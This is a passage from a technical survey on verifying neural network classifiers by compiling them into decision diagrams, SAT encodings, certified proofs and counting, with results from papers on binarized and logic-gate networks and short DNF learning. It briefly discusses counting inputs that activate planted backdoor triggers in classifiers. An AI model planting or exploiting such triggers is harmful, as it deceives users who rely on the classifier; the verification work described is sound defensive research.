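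The two averages differ because almost all possible images are noise, and a network can seem very robust on noise by giving nearly all of it the same answer. A theorem Lawrence Harper proved in 1966 shows which functions keep inputs as far as possible from a change of answer. It implies that a function of 256 bits that gives each answer equally often can't have an average robustness above about 7. To reach its average of 11.77, the first network has to give the same answer to at least about 90% of all images. The average over all images therefore partly measures how lopsided the network's answers are on noise. The average over test images is more relevant for reading handwriting, and by that measure the first network's lead is much smaller.

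Compiled networks can also speed up explanations. Bertossi and León's *Compiling Neural Network Classifiers into Boolean Circuits for Efficient Shap-Score Computation* converts binary networks to d-DNNFs and uses them to compute Shap scores, which divide the credit for a prediction among the input features. Computing the scores from the d-DNNFs was far faster than computing them by running the original network.

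### Small results that are hard to reach

Substituting one neuron at a time can require far more memory than the final diagram. Suppose one part of a network computes the AND of 20 clauses, $(a_1 \lor b_1) \land \dots \land (a_{20} \lor b_{20})$. Another neuron checks whether all the $a$ inputs are 1, and the output neuron fires if both results are 1. Every clause is true when all the $a$ inputs are 1, so the network only checks whether all the $a$ inputs are 1. A diagram for this needs 20 nodes. But a compiler that tests all the $a$ inputs before the $b$ inputs first has to build the diagram for the clauses, which has 2,097,150 nodes in that order, as the previous section showed.

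A better variable order would solve the problem here, but unless P = NP, no compiler can always avoid long computations when the result is small. We can write any CNF as a network, with one neuron for each clause and another that ANDs the clauses. If no input satisfies the CNF, the final diagram is the constant 0. Suppose a compiler always finished in time polynomial in the sizes of the network and the final diagram. We could run it for the longest time it could take to produce a diagram as small as the constant 0. The CNF would be unsatisfiable exactly when the compiler returned 0 within that time, so we could solve every SAT problem in polynomial time.

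Other classifiers can also take a long time to compile even when the resulting diagram is small. Bayesian networks describe how variables depend on each other probabilistically, without the naive Bayes assumption that each feature is separate evidence. *Compiling Bayesian Network Classifiers into Decision Graphs* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2019) gives a method for compiling them, with guarantees on time and size. In his thesis, Shih applied this method to Andes, a model of students' skills in physics. One Andes classifier uses 24 yes/no features to judge whether a student can solve kinematics problems. Its diagram has only 47 nodes but took over three hours to compile, mostly because of the many probability calculations. The diagram showed that the classifier is increasing in every feature. The largest classifier in these experiments had 38 features, and its diagram of 22,508 nodes took 25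 hours to compile.

Random forests are easy to write as circuits. As Darwiche explains, we can convert each tree separately and feed the trees' outputs into a circuit that takes the majority vote. But the combined circuit may lack the structure that makes questions easy to answer, even if every tree's circuit has it. The slow step is again converting the circuit into a more restricted form that has this structure.

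### Learning the diagram from counterexamples

Another approach avoids large intermediate diagrams by starting with a very small one and correcting it. Shih's thesis describes such a method, based on an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning simple machines from queries.

1. Start with a small OBDD as a guess.
2. Write both the network and the guess as CNFs, and have a SAT solver look for an input on which they disagree.
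3. If it finds one, run the network on further inputs to locate the mistake, and add a node to the guess.
4. If it proves that there is none, the guess is correct.

The guess never becomes larger than the final diagram, but the SAT solver has to search for a disagreement after every correction. For a final diagram of $N$ nodes over $m$ variables, the method needs $N$ of these searches and about $6N^2 + N \log m$ runs of the network, or about 13 million runs for 1,469 nodes.

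To make the searches easier, Shih mostly compiled networks only for images within a certain number of flips of a chosen image. The diagram may give wrong answers outside this neighbourhood. Compiling a convolutional network that tells zeros from eights with 97% accuracy took seven and a half minutes and produced a 1,469-node diagram for the 377.5 billion images within six flips of a particular zero. The diagram showed that the network misclassified 20,413,779 of these images, or 0.005%, whereas a single SAT search can only show that such errors exist. For an image of an eight, the diagram had 3,345 nodes and the error rate was 0.05%.

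The fully connected network was much slower to compile, though it had only five hidden neurons. Covering the 704 million images within seven pixel flips of a zero took 36 minutes. A computer could run such a small network on all of those images in well under a minute, so compiling was a slow way to find the errors in this case. Compiling was harder still around images unlike the training data. For a drawing of a smile, covering just the 679,121 images within four flips took 56 minutes and produced 6,048 nodes. Shih did compile a convolutional network for all possible images of 8 by 8 pixels.

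### Binarized networks

In a binarized neural network, all weights are +1 or −1, which makes each neuron much easier to compile. If the inputs are also written as +1 and −1, each input adds 1 to the sum if it matches the sign of its weight and subtracts 1 if it doesn't. A neuron therefore fires exactly when at least $k$ inputs match, for some threshold $k$. These networks usually rescale the sum before the step activation, but this only changes $k$ or reverses the condition.

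As with a majority vote, the diagram only needs two counts, here of matches and mismatches, so $k(n - k + 1)$ nodes are enough. Even with 784 inputs and $k = 392$, that is only 154,056 nodes.

*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) builds on this to compile whole networks. The program goes through the network layer by layer and keeps a diagram of which inputs produce which pattern of hidden outputs. It ignores hidden patterns that no input can produce. It also combines the neurons of a layer in halves, which was about twice as fast as adding them one at a time. The program ends up with one diagram for each class.

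They trained networks to recognise all ten handwritten digits from images of various sizes and tried to compile five of the networks for every possible input. Each attempt ran on one processor core for up to eight hours.

| Input pixels | Hidden neurons per layer | Accuracy | Compilation time | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | 12% | almost none | 288 |
| 16 | 32 | 29% | 0.8 seconds | 18,864 |
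| 16 | 64, 32 | 25% | 28 seconds | 17,636 |
| 36 | 15, 10 | 27% | 3 hours | 152,830,875 |
| 64 | 10 | 49% | stopped after 8 hours | unknown |

Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time, so none of the networks that compiled completely recognised digits well. Exhaustive testing would also have been faster for the 36-pixel network. By a rough count, that network needs 4,000 logic gates, so a single core could run it on all 69 billion inputs in about 25 minutes, using the method from the first section. The diagram is worth the extra time only if there are many questions to answer, and with 153 million nodes, each answer still takes a while.

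Shi and colleagues compiled a network with 256 input pixels into a form that covers every possible image. The number of input variables is therefore a poor guide to whether a network will compile. The task matters, since distinguishing two digits is easier than distinguishing ten, and so does the way the neurons are connected.

For larger networks, Zhang and colleagues compiled only the neighbourhood of a chosen image, as Shih had done. On a network with 64 inputs, their program took about 3 seconds to cover all images within six flips of the chosen one, much faster than learning by queries, which had taken 403 seconds on a smaller network.

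The width of the hidden layers mattered more than the size of the image. With 100 pixels and a single hidden layer of 100 neurons, neighbourhoods of four flips took 11 minutes on average, and neighbourhoods of six flips ran out of memory on all ten test images. With 784 pixels but only 30 to 50 neurons in each of four hidden layers, four flips took 7 seconds and six flips took 4 minutes. A wide layer can produce many more patterns of hidden outputs, and the diagram must record which inputs lead to each.

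The 784-pixel network was 88% accurate. For eight of the ten test images, Zhang and colleagues proved that flipping up to six pixels never changes the network's answer. The network misclassified one of the other two images without any changes, and flipping a single pixel was enough to cause an error on the other. Exact counts also made it possible to test NPAQ, a program that estimates the number of errors near an image. Its estimates were supposed to be within a stated margin at least 80% of the time, but they were within it in 89 of 115 cases, or 77%.

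*Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version of the program that spreads the work over several processor cores. This made it considerably faster, but the largest networks it handled were the same size as in 2021, with 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons. These experiments are several years old, so newer computers and compilers may well do better. The proofs also cover only the neighbourhoods, which are tiny compared with the full set of inputs. About 320 trillion of the roughly $10^{236}$ possible 784-pixel images are within six flips of a given image.

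## Can a property be checked without writing the rule out?

An engineer can check a single property without writing out a DNF or a decision diagram. A SAT solver can search the network's compact circuit for an input that breaks the property, and if it proves that no such input exists, the property holds for every input. Compilation can take a long time because it turns the circuit into a form that answers many questions quickly, which a single check doesn't require.

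### From gates to clauses

SAT solvers take a CNF as input, and converting a circuit directly can make it enormous. The majority of 21 inputs takes a few hundred gates but 352,716 clauses. In 1968, Grigori Tseitin described a way around this. Each gate's output gets a variable of its own, and a few clauses force that variable to have the right value. The neuron's circuit, $[\lnot C \land (A \lor B)] \lor [C \land A \land B]$, has four gates:

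| Gate | Clauses |
|---|---|
| $g_1 = A \lor B$ | $(\lnot g_1 \lor A \lor B)$, $(g_1 \lor \lnot A)$, $(g_1 \lor \lnot B)$ |
| $g_2 = \lnot C \land g_1$ | $(\lnot g_2 \lor \lnot C)$, $(\lnot g_2 \lor g_1)$, $(g_2 \lor C \lor \lnot g_1)$ |
| $g_3 = C \land A \land B$ | $(\lnot g_3 \lor C)$, $(\lnot g_3 \lor A)$, $(\lnot g_3 \lor B)$, $(g_3 \lor \lnot C \lor \lnot A \lor \lnot B)$ |
| $g_4 = g_2 \lor g_3$ | $(\lnot g_4 \lor g_2 \lor g_3)$, $(g_4 \lor \lnot g_2)$, $(g_4 \lor \lnot g_3)$ |

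For each setting of A, B and C, exactly one setting of the gate variables satisfies all 13 clauses, and in that setting $g_4$ equals the neuron's output. A two-input gate needs at most four clauses, so 10,000 such gates need at most 40,000 clauses.

Suppose we want to prove that the neuron fires whenever A and B are both 1. We add the negated property, which is the three one-literal clauses A, B and $\lnot g_4$. The solver then looks for clauses in which all literals but one are false and sets the remaining literal to true. Since $g_4$ is 0, $g_2$ and $g_3$ must be 0. C must then be 0 because A and B are 1 and $g_3$ is 0, and $g_1$ must be 1 because A is 1. Now every literal in $(g_2 \lor C \lor \lnot g_1)$ is false, so the clauses are unsatisfiable and the property holds for both values of C.

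If we weaken the condition to "A is 1", we add only A and $\lnot g_4$. The same steps give $g_1 = 1$, $g_2 = g_3 = 0$, then C = 1 and B = 0. No clause is violated, so the solver has found the counterexample 101.

Checking a property of pairs of input assignments requires two copies of the clauses. To check that the neuron is increasing in A, we give both copies the same B and C and look for a case where the copy with A = 0 fires and the copy with A = 1 doesn't. The first copy fires only if C = 0, and the second fails to fire only if C = 1. Since they share C, no such case exists.

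### Proofs that another program can check

In larger problems, these forced steps usually run out before the solver reaches an answer. It then guesses a value and continues. If the guess leads to a contradiction, the solver identifies the values that caused it, adds a clause that rules out that combination, and backtracks. The added clause can exclude a very large number of inputs at once.

When a solver finds an input that violates the property, we can confirm the violation by running the classifier on that input. A result of "unsatisfiable", meaning that no such input exists, is harder to trust because a bug in the solver could produce it. Solvers therefore record the clauses they learn, and a simpler program checks that each one follows from earlier clauses.

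*Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) includes a short example about our neuron, with different variable names. The example shows that the neuron fires whenever three conditions hold: A is 1 or C is 0, B is 1 if A is 1, and an odd number of the inputs are 1. The proof assumes that the neuron's output $y$ is 0 and derives a contradiction.

| Line | Clause | Reason |
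|---|---|---|
| 1 | $A \lor \lnot C$ | given |
| 2 | $\lnot A \lor B$ | given |
| 3 | $\lnot y$ | negated property |
| 4 | $\lnot A \lor \lnot B$ | neuron's rule and line 3 |
| 5 | $C \lor \lnot B$ | neuron's rule and line 3 |
| 6 | $\lnot B$ | lines 1, 4 and 5 |
| 7 | $\lnot A$ | lines 2 and 6 |
| 8 | $\lnot C$ | lines 1 and 7 |
| 9 | $A \lor B \lor C$ | odd number of 1s |
| 10 | contradiction | lines 6 to 9 |

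A silent neuron meets at most one of its conditions "A is 1", "B is 1" and "C is 0", which gives lines 4 and 5. The solver derived line 6 by first setting B to 1. That forces A to be 0 and C to be 1, which contradicts line 1.

Proofs of this kind can become enormous. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled a question about Pythagorean triples with a proof of about 200 terabytes, and Heule's proof about Schur numbers the following year took about two petabytes. Some simple facts have no short proof of this kind. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that showing that $n + 1$ pigeons don't fit into $n$ holes takes exponentially many steps if a proof can only combine clauses. Theproof is short in a system that can also add up inequalities. Neurons add up their inputs, so the choice of proof system matters for them too.

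Checking a verification program's proofs is worth the effort because these programs make mistakes. Yang and colleagues note that entrants in the annual neural network verification competition have repeatedly returned wrong answers. Proof checking also exposed a bug in their own solver that would have been hard to find by ordinary testing. The solver sometimes reversed the signs of a neuron's inputs without updating the lists that tracked them, and so derived false conclusions. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes solvers built for narrow families of formulas, one of which returns "unknown" when it can't produce a proof in a supported format.

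### Logic gate networks

A logic gate network is already a circuit when training ends. Each node applies one of the 16 possible two-input Boolean operations to two outputs of the previous layer. The wiring is random and fixed, so training chooses only the operations. To make gradient descent possible, each node starts as a weighted mixture of all 16 operations, rewritten to accept numbers between 0 and 1. For example, $a$ AND $b$ becomes $ab$, and $a$ XOR $b$ becomes $a + b - 2ab$. After training, each node keeps a single operation. The resulting circuit can still be hard for people to read (see the next section).

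Kresse and colleagues tested whether a SAT solver could prove the fairness and robustness properties described in the first section. Their formula contains two copies of the network and a condition that both inputs obey the feature codes. Another circuit sorts each class's output bits with the 1s first, so the $k$-th sorted bit is 1 exactly when the class has at least $k$ votes. If there are 100 votes in total and confidence must exceed 0.6, the formula requires the 61st sorted bit of some class to be 1.

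They trained networks with three layers of 50, 100, 150, 200, 250 or 300 gates on five datasets, five times for each size.

| Dataset | People | Categorical features | Numeric features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Adult (income) | 46,033 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Law School | 21,982 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| COMPAS (re-arrest) | 60,798 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Adult, five income brackets | 195,665 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

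The solver was Kissat. According to *ReVEAL* (2025), Kissat is good at comparing large circuits that contain many small identical parts. This probably helps when a formula contains the same network twice. For each model, Kresse and colleagues searched, to within 0.05, for the lowest confidence level above which no violation exists.

With a limit of eight hours, they found this level for gender and ethnicity in every model except the German Credit models with more than 100 gates per layer. For gender, the search finished for only one German Credit model with 150 gates per layer and for none of the larger ones. A single query could take less than 10 seconds, as it did for one of the largest COMPAS models and one of the smallest German Credit models. Queries took longer near the level where violations disappear, and enlarging the output layer slowed them much more than enlarging the earlier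 layers.

For ethnicity, the required confidence stayed level or fell as the networks grew, but for gender it sometimes rose. The small German Credit model was fair with respect to age at any confidence level. Kresse and colleagues confirmed that, for every fairness result, some input reaches the required confidence. This was not true of every robustness result. When the numeric features in the two-class Adult data could differ by four or five brackets, no input was confident enough for the guarantee to apply. Even a useful guarantee excludes the least confident predictions, where changing gender or ethnicity seems most likely to change the answer.

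SAT solving was not always the best method for these datasets. If the 12 categorical features in German Credit had four values each and each numeric feature were split into five brackets, there would be about 10 billion valid inputs. A processor core could run a 450-gate network on all of them and count the votes in a few minutes. Trying every input would probably have answered the fairness queries that Kissat could not finish in eight hours.

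Conventional neural networks seem harder to check. Kresse and colleagues report that in an earlier study of such networks on two of the same tasks, Biswas and Rajan found violations or ran out of time but never proved a network fair. With a direct encoding and a three-day limit, Biswas and Rajan could reach a verdict on only one network.

### Binarized networks

The use of SAT solvers on deep networks goes back to *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017). The paper gave the first exact translation of a deep network into a Boolean formula and used it to check the robustness of medium-sized image classifiers.

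Each neuron in a binarized network fires if at least $k$ of its $n$ inputs match the signs of its weights. Expressing this in clauses takes many extra variables for counting, and a network of a few hundred neurons can need millions of clauses. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, avoided this by building the counting into their solver, MiniSatCS. If a neuron has to fire and $n - k$ inputs already fail to match, the solver immediately sets all the others to match. With the counting built in, MiniSatCS could handle networks with thousands of neurons, but it couldn't produce proofs.

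Yang and colleagues added proofs and roughly doubled the speed. They used 960 robustness questions from *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019), a study of networks with one to three hidden layers of 50 to 200 neurons. Each question is whether changing a limited number of pixels in a given image can change the network's answer. It can in 835 cases, and the table shows how many of the other 125 each method settled with a 500-second limit.

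| Method | Solved | Solved and proof checked |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses only (CaDiCaL) | 77 | 77 |
| Linear inequalities (RoundingSat) | 123 | 67 |
| Neurons built in (Yang and colleagues) | 125 | 124 |

RoundingSat solved nearly every case, but its checker confirmed little more than half of the proofs in time. The method with built-in neurons needs one proof line where the others may need many, so its proofs are quicker to check. These results show that certified proofs of robustness around particular images are practical for networks with up to about 50,000 weights.

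### How hard checking is in the worst case

Goyal and Dutta (2026) prove in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* that deciding whether a binarized network ever gives a particular output is NP-complete. In their proof, they write a CNF as a network, as in the previous section, and show that binarized weights are enough. For example, if true is +1 and false is −1, the sign of $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + 2$ is −1 only if all three inputs are false, so a neuron that computes it acts as a clause.

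A small change to the property can make the problem much easier. Suppose a rectangular patch hides part of an image. Finding a patch that changes the answer is NP-complete if each pixel in the patch can have its own value, but takes polynomial time if the whole patch has a single colour $c$. In the single-colour case, the weighted sum in each first-layer neuron has the form $mc + q$, so the neuron switches at most once as $c$ increases. With 200 first-layer neurons, the answer can change at no more than 200 values of $c$. Testing those values and one colour in each gap between or beyond them takes at most 401 runs for each position of the patch.

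People sometimes extract if-then rules from a network to explain its behaviour, often with methods that don't guarantee the rules are right. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) shows that checking such rules is coNP-complete for most of the types studied. This holds for Boolean networks and ReLU networks, whose neurons output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. So if a proof format had a short proof for every true rule, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers doubt.

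Wurm's basic proof for Boolean networks puts the difficulty in the rule being checked. The rule's condition can be any CNF and its conclusion is always false, so the rule holds exactly when the CNF is unsatisfiable, whatever the network does. Extracted rules are usually much simpler. Goyal and Dutta's construction avoids the need for a complicated rule by putting the CNF into the network and checking only that the output is never +1.

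Wurm also finds that a finite list of rules can always describe a Boolean network completely, since its truth table is such a list. But no finite set of if-then rules of the kinds he studies can do this for a ReLU network unless its output is constant, because one can always alter the network slightly within some small region without breaking any of the rules.

Verifying a narrow network can still be hard if the network is deep. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a ReLU network receives a list of true/false values as one number between 0 and 1. Each base-4 digit is 1 for true and 3 for false, so "true, false" becomes 0.13 in base 4, or 7/16. The network processes the digits in turn and records which clauses they satisfy. Verification is NP-complete with three neurons per layer if the input is always a valid code, and with four if the input can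 be any number between 0 and 1. With one neuron per layer, verification takes polynomial time. The complexity is still an open question for two neurons per layer, and for three when any number between 0 and 1 is allowed.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) uses such constructions to turn SAT formulas into 96 ReLU networks for testing verification programs.

### Counting violations

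Networks learn from samples, so finding one input that breaks a property is unsurprising, and counting all such inputs is often more useful. Baluta and colleagues prove that this counting is #P-hard for binarized networks, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any CNF formula.

The class PP contains the yes/no version of counting. A question is in PP if it asks whether at least half of all candidates pass some quick check. For example, John Gill and Janos Simon showed in the 1970s that "Does this CNF hold on at least half of all inputs?" is PP-complete.

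Answers about halves are enough to find an exact count. To ask whether a formula $F$ with $n$ variables has at least $s$ solutions, take a formula $G$ with exactly $2^n - s$ solutions and add a new variable $x$:

$$(x \lor F) \land (\lnot x \lor G)$$

The new formula requires $F$ to hold when $x$ is 0 and $G$ to hold when $x$ is 1, so its number of solutions is the sum of theirs. At least half of its $2^{n+1}$ assignments are solutions exactly when $F$ has at least $s$ solutions. Let $F$ be true exactly when our neuron fires. For $s = 4$, the new formula has 4 + 4 = 8 solutions out of 16, so the answer is yes. For $s = 5$, it has 4 + 3 = 7, so the answer is no, and the neuron fires on exactly four inputs. When $s = 1$, the question is whether $F$ has any solution, so PP questions are at least as hard as SAT.

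The "at least half" question is a surprising exception if no clause has more than a fixed number of literals. Akmal and Williams (2021), in *MAJORITY-3SAT (and Related Problems) in Polynomial Time*, show that it then takes only linear time. A clause with three literals on different variables rules out one eighth of all assignments. If six such clauses share no variables, at most $(7/8)^6$, or 45%, of assignments satisfy them all, and the answer is no. If only a few clauses can be found that share no variables, every clause contains at least one variable from some small set, and the algorithm exploits that structure.

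The clauses for a circuit are also short, but this doesn't make the question easy for networks. The neuron's clauses have seven variables, and therefore 128 possible assignments. The neuron fires on at least half of its inputs exactly when at least 4 of these assignments satisfy the clauses with $g_4 = 1$. Each additional gate halves the required share, but the fast algorithm only works for a fixed share.

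The same exception affects a result by Bournez and colleagues, who state that a majority question about narrow networks is PP-complete. Their proof assumes that the corresponding question for three-literal clauses is PP-complete, but Akmal and Williams had shown that this question is easy. The proof can probably be repaired, because the network goes through all the variables for every clause. The same construction should therefore also work for clauses of any length, where the majority question is PP-complete.

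### Estimating the count

Approximate counting is more practical. Baluta and colleagues' program, NPAQ, gives an estimate $r$ of the true count $N$ such that

$$\Pr\left[\frac{N}{1+\varepsilon} \le r \le (1+\varepsilon)N\right] \ge 1 - \delta$$

The user chooses the margin $\varepsilon$ and the failure probability $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.2$, a true count of one million gives an estimate between about 556,000 and 1.8 million at least 80% of the time. NPAQ fell slightly short of 80% in the previous section's test, but the number of cases was small, so the shortfall could easily be due to chance.

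The method adds random parity conditions, such as "an odd number of these inputs are 1". Each condition removes about half of the solutions. Once few enough are left, a SAT solver lists them all, and the program doubles the count once for each condition. For example, our neuron fires on 010, 100, 110 and 111. Requiring exactly one of A and C to be 1 leaves 100 and 110, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, which is correct. Requiring an odd number of 1s among all three inputs would leave three solutions and give an estimate of 6. Repeating this with different conditions makes a bad estimate less likely.

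This can work even when violations are far too rare for random testing. The classifier in the first section with 60 inputs and a 40-bit trigger has $2^{20}$ violations among $2^{60}$ inputs. About 14 parity conditions would leave roughly 64 of them for the solver to list, whereas random testing would need trillions of runs to find one. However, the parity conditions can make the solver's search harder.

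Baluta and colleagues applied NPAQ to 84 networks that recognise digits or predict income. NPAQ finished 97.1% of 1,056 counting problems within 24 hours each. Networks trained with two defences against small changes to their inputs were less robust than undefended ones. In networks with a planted trigger, the attack's success rate on test images could differ greatly from its rate on all inputs containing the trigger. But NPAQ gives every bit pattern equal weight, so most of the inputs it counts look nothing like real data.

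A count can also have a certificate, which lists the solutions left after adding the parity conditions and proves that there are no others. The certificate shows that the program followed the method correctly, but it can't rule out an unlucky random choice. With a limit of 5,000 seconds, Yang and colleagues produced certified counts for 827 of the 960 robustness questions, compared with 41 when they expressed the neurons in clauses. The clause version had to record the values of a huge number of extra variables for each solution.

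### Which classifiers can be checked directly?

*On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) compares seven families of classifiers on nine questions. The table gives the answers for our neuron, using 111 for questions about one input and 1 for questions about one output.

| Question | Answer for the neuron |
|---|---|
| Which of the input's 1s are enough to keep the answer if the rest become 0? (fewest possible) | A alone or B alone |
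| Which prime implicant explains the answer? | A ∧ B |
| Which closest inputs get the other answer? | 011 and 101 |
| How many inputs get this output? | 4 |
| Which inputs are they? | 010, 100, 110, 111 |
| Is any feature always on, or always off, for this output? | No |
| Is any feature irrelevant? | No |
| In which features is the classifier monotone? | Increasing in A and B, decreasing in C |
| How far is the input from the most distant one with the same output? | 2 flips |

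For decision trees, each of the nine questions can be answered in polynomial time, and when a question has many answers, an algorithm can list them with polynomial delay between one and the next. All nine questions are NP-hard for the other six families, which are DNFs, decision lists, random forests, boosted trees, networks of neurons with step activations, and binarized networks.

Most of these families are hard because they can represent any CNF. A decision list is a series of if-then rules in which the first matching rule decides the output. It can represent a CNF with one rule per clause that outputs 0 if the clause is false, and a final rule that outputs 1. A random forest can do the same with one small tree for each of $m$ clauses and $m - 1$ trees that always output 0. A majority of the $2m - 1$ trees then outputs 1 only if every clause is true.

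DNFs do worse here than in the second section, where some questions about them could be answered quickly, because Audemard and colleagues count a question as easy only if it is easy for both outputs. For a DNF, it is usually easy for only one. The comparison leaves out compiled forms such as OBDDs and SDDs, which can answer many of these questions quickly once someone has managed to build them.

Decision trees are therefore the only one of the seven families guaranteed to be fast to check. For the others, an engineer can still give the circuit to a SAT solver, which worked for many of the networks above, but nobody can guarantee in advance that the solver will finish.

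## Can a classifier be trained so that its logic stays short?

Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a network's logic stays short, so compilers can run out of memory and SAT solvers can run out of time. An engineer can avoid this by restricting the classifier before training so that its formula can't grow beyond a known size. Such restrictions can reduce accuracy by an amount that depends on the data. They can keep the formula short enough for a person to read, which means perhaps a dozen terms, or only short enough for a program to check, which can mean millions.

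### Limiting the length of terms

*Interpretable DNFs* (Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel, 2025) studies classifiers in which at most $k$ features are enough to explain any decision. This means the function and its negation both have DNFs with at most $k$ literals per term. The neuron from the first section meets the condition with $k = 2$, because its negation is (¬A ∧ ¬B) ∨ (¬A ∧ C) ∨ (¬B ∧ C). A majority vote of 21 inputs needs $k = 11$, and parity of $n$ inputs needs $k = n$.

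The condition is strict, because every function that meets it has a decision tree of depth at most $k^2$. Several researchers, including Manuel Blum and Russell Impagliazzo, proved this in the late 1980s. We can build the tree as follows.

1. Each term of the function clashes with each term of the negation, meaning that some variable is plain in one and negated in the other. Otherwise some input would satisfy both terms, and its output would have to be both 1 and 0.
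2. Pick any term of the function and test all its variables, of which there are at most $k$. Every term of the negation contains at least one of these variables. The answers either rule that term out or make it at least one literal shorter.
3. What remains is again a function and its negation, so repeat step 2. After at most $k$ rounds, the negation's terms have no literals left. The output is 0 if one of them has survived and 1 if none has.

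For the neuron, we can pick A ∧ B and test both variables. If A is 1 and B is 0, all that remains of the negation is C, so we test C and stop at depth 3.

With $k = 3$, the tree has depth at most 9 and at most $2^9 = 512$ leaves. Cooper and colleagues also prove that the function has a DNF with at most $k^k$ terms, however many features there are.

| k | Maximum depth | Maximum leaves | Maximum terms |
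|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 512 | 27 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 256 |
| 5 | 25 | 33.6 million | 3,125 |
| 6 | 36 | 68.7 billion | 46,656 |

Neither limit can be lowered in general. The function (A ∧ B) ∨ (C ∧ D) has $k = 2$ and needs a tree of depth 4. An AND of $k$ clauses, each with $k$ inputs of its own, needs $k^k$ terms. A checking program can work directly from the two short DNFs without building the tree.

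Trees of depth $k$ automatically meet the condition. Cooper and colleagues propose an alternative called the nested $k$-DNF, which starts from a $k \times k$ grid of literals. Each term takes some literals from the left end of each row, up to $k$ in total. The negation also has short terms. When the output is 0, every term contains a false literal, so it also contains the leftmost false literal in the same row. These leftmost false literals, at most one per row and so at most $k$ in total, are therefore enough to force a 0.

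They compared these formulas with trees from CART, a standard tree-learning program, on 11 small datasets. The table shows their results averaged over the datasets. It has two accuracy columns for nested DNFs because a nested DNF can describe either the inputs with output 1 or those with output 0.

| k | Tree accuracy | Nested DNF for 1s | Nested DNF for 0s | Leaves per tree | Terms per DNF for 1s |
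|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.3% | 79.4% | 79.0% | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 82.3% | 81.6% | 81.5% | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 84.5% | 82.6% | 83.1% | 11.6 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 85.9% | 82.3% | 83.5% | 18.0 | 4.9 |
| 6 | 87.1% | 82.8% | 84.0% | 26.8 | 7.1 |

Cooper and colleagues call the two families comparable, which is fair for $k = 2$ and 3. At larger $k$, the trees keep improving while the nested DNFs mostly don't. The difference also varies by dataset. With $k = 6$, trees scored 99% and nested DNFs 90% at detecting forged banknotes, but nested DNFs were about two points better at predicting diabetes. The nested DNFs are shorter, although a tree's leaves cover both outputs and a DNF's terms cover only one.

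### Searching for short formulas

Using very few features also keeps a formula short. Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable classifiers for tabular data via feature selection and discretization*, turn each numeric feature into one bit by splitting it at the median, then select up to ten bits. Ten bits have only 1,024 patterns. For each pattern in the training data, the formula gives the more common answer, so no other formula on the same bits makes fewer training errors. The program tries every number of bits from one to ten and keeps the smallest number whose accuracy on held-out data is within one percentage point of the best.

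| Dataset | Bits used (average) | Short formula | Random forest | XGBoost (boosted trees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 3.8 | 95.9% | 97.4% | 97.1% |
| Heart Disease | 3.9 | 81.2% | 81.8% | 80.8% |
| Hepatitis | 2.7 | 80.7% | 78.2% | 79.0% |
| Colon (gene activity) | 2.1 | 80.6% | 83.9% | 72.6% |

In two of the ten Heart Disease runs, the formula was $(p_1 \land p_2) \lor (p_1 \land \lnot p_3) \lor (p_2 \land \lnot p_3)$, the same majority vote as our neuron. Its inputs are based on a blood vessel test, a thallium scan and chest pain. The loss in accuracy was larger on harder datasets. On road safety data, one three-term formula reached 73.2%, while the large models averaged 83.2%.

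Jaakkola and colleagues also prove how much data guarantees a nearly optimal formula. For three bits, about 378,000 examples guarantee, with 99% confidence, a formula within five percentage points of the best possible one. The paper gives the figure as 18,887 because its calculation divides by 0.05 instead of by 0.05 squared, as the theorem requires. Only one of the 12 datasets is large enough for this guarantee, so the good results on small datasets are supported by the test scores, not by the theorem.

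An older method searches through all formulas in order of length. It was about as accurate as the new method on most of the seven datasets where both were tested, but on six of them it took over 24 hours per run with eight processor cores. The new method usually took seconds or minutes on a laptop.

Pammer, Fürnkranz and Sinnl (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, optimise all the terms of a DNF together. Integer programming minimises a cost subject to linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Here the variable $w_{ij}$ is 1 if term $j$ contains literal $i$, and $x_{ki}$ is the value of literal $i$ in training example $k$. If the right answer for example $k$ is 0, every term must contain a literal that is false for it. Otherwise the error variable $e_k$ has to be 1:

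$$e_k \ge 1 - \sum_{i:\,x_{ki}=0} w_{ij} \quad \text{for every term } j$$

If the right answer is 1, at least one term must have all its literals true. Training minimizes the number of errors plus a penalty for each literal. On the Adult income data, the penalty per literal equals about one training error, so a literal stays only if it prevents more than about one error.

Pammer and colleagues' program averaged 98.9% accuracy on nine standard datasets, with time limits from 30 seconds to two hours. A SAT-based method for learning DNFs averaged 97.5%, CART 97.3%, and the rule learners LORD and RIPPER 96.8% and 94.3%. But the labels in some of these datasets follow exact rules. In the tic-tac-toe data, the task is to recognise a win for X, and the rule is an OR of eight terms, one for each line of three squares. Pammer and colleagues' program scored 100% on this dataset. The best nested DNF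 with $k = 5$ scored 78%, although terms of at most five literals are enough to express both the rule and its negation. The lower score therefore comes from the nested shape or the greedy search for it, not from the limit on term length.

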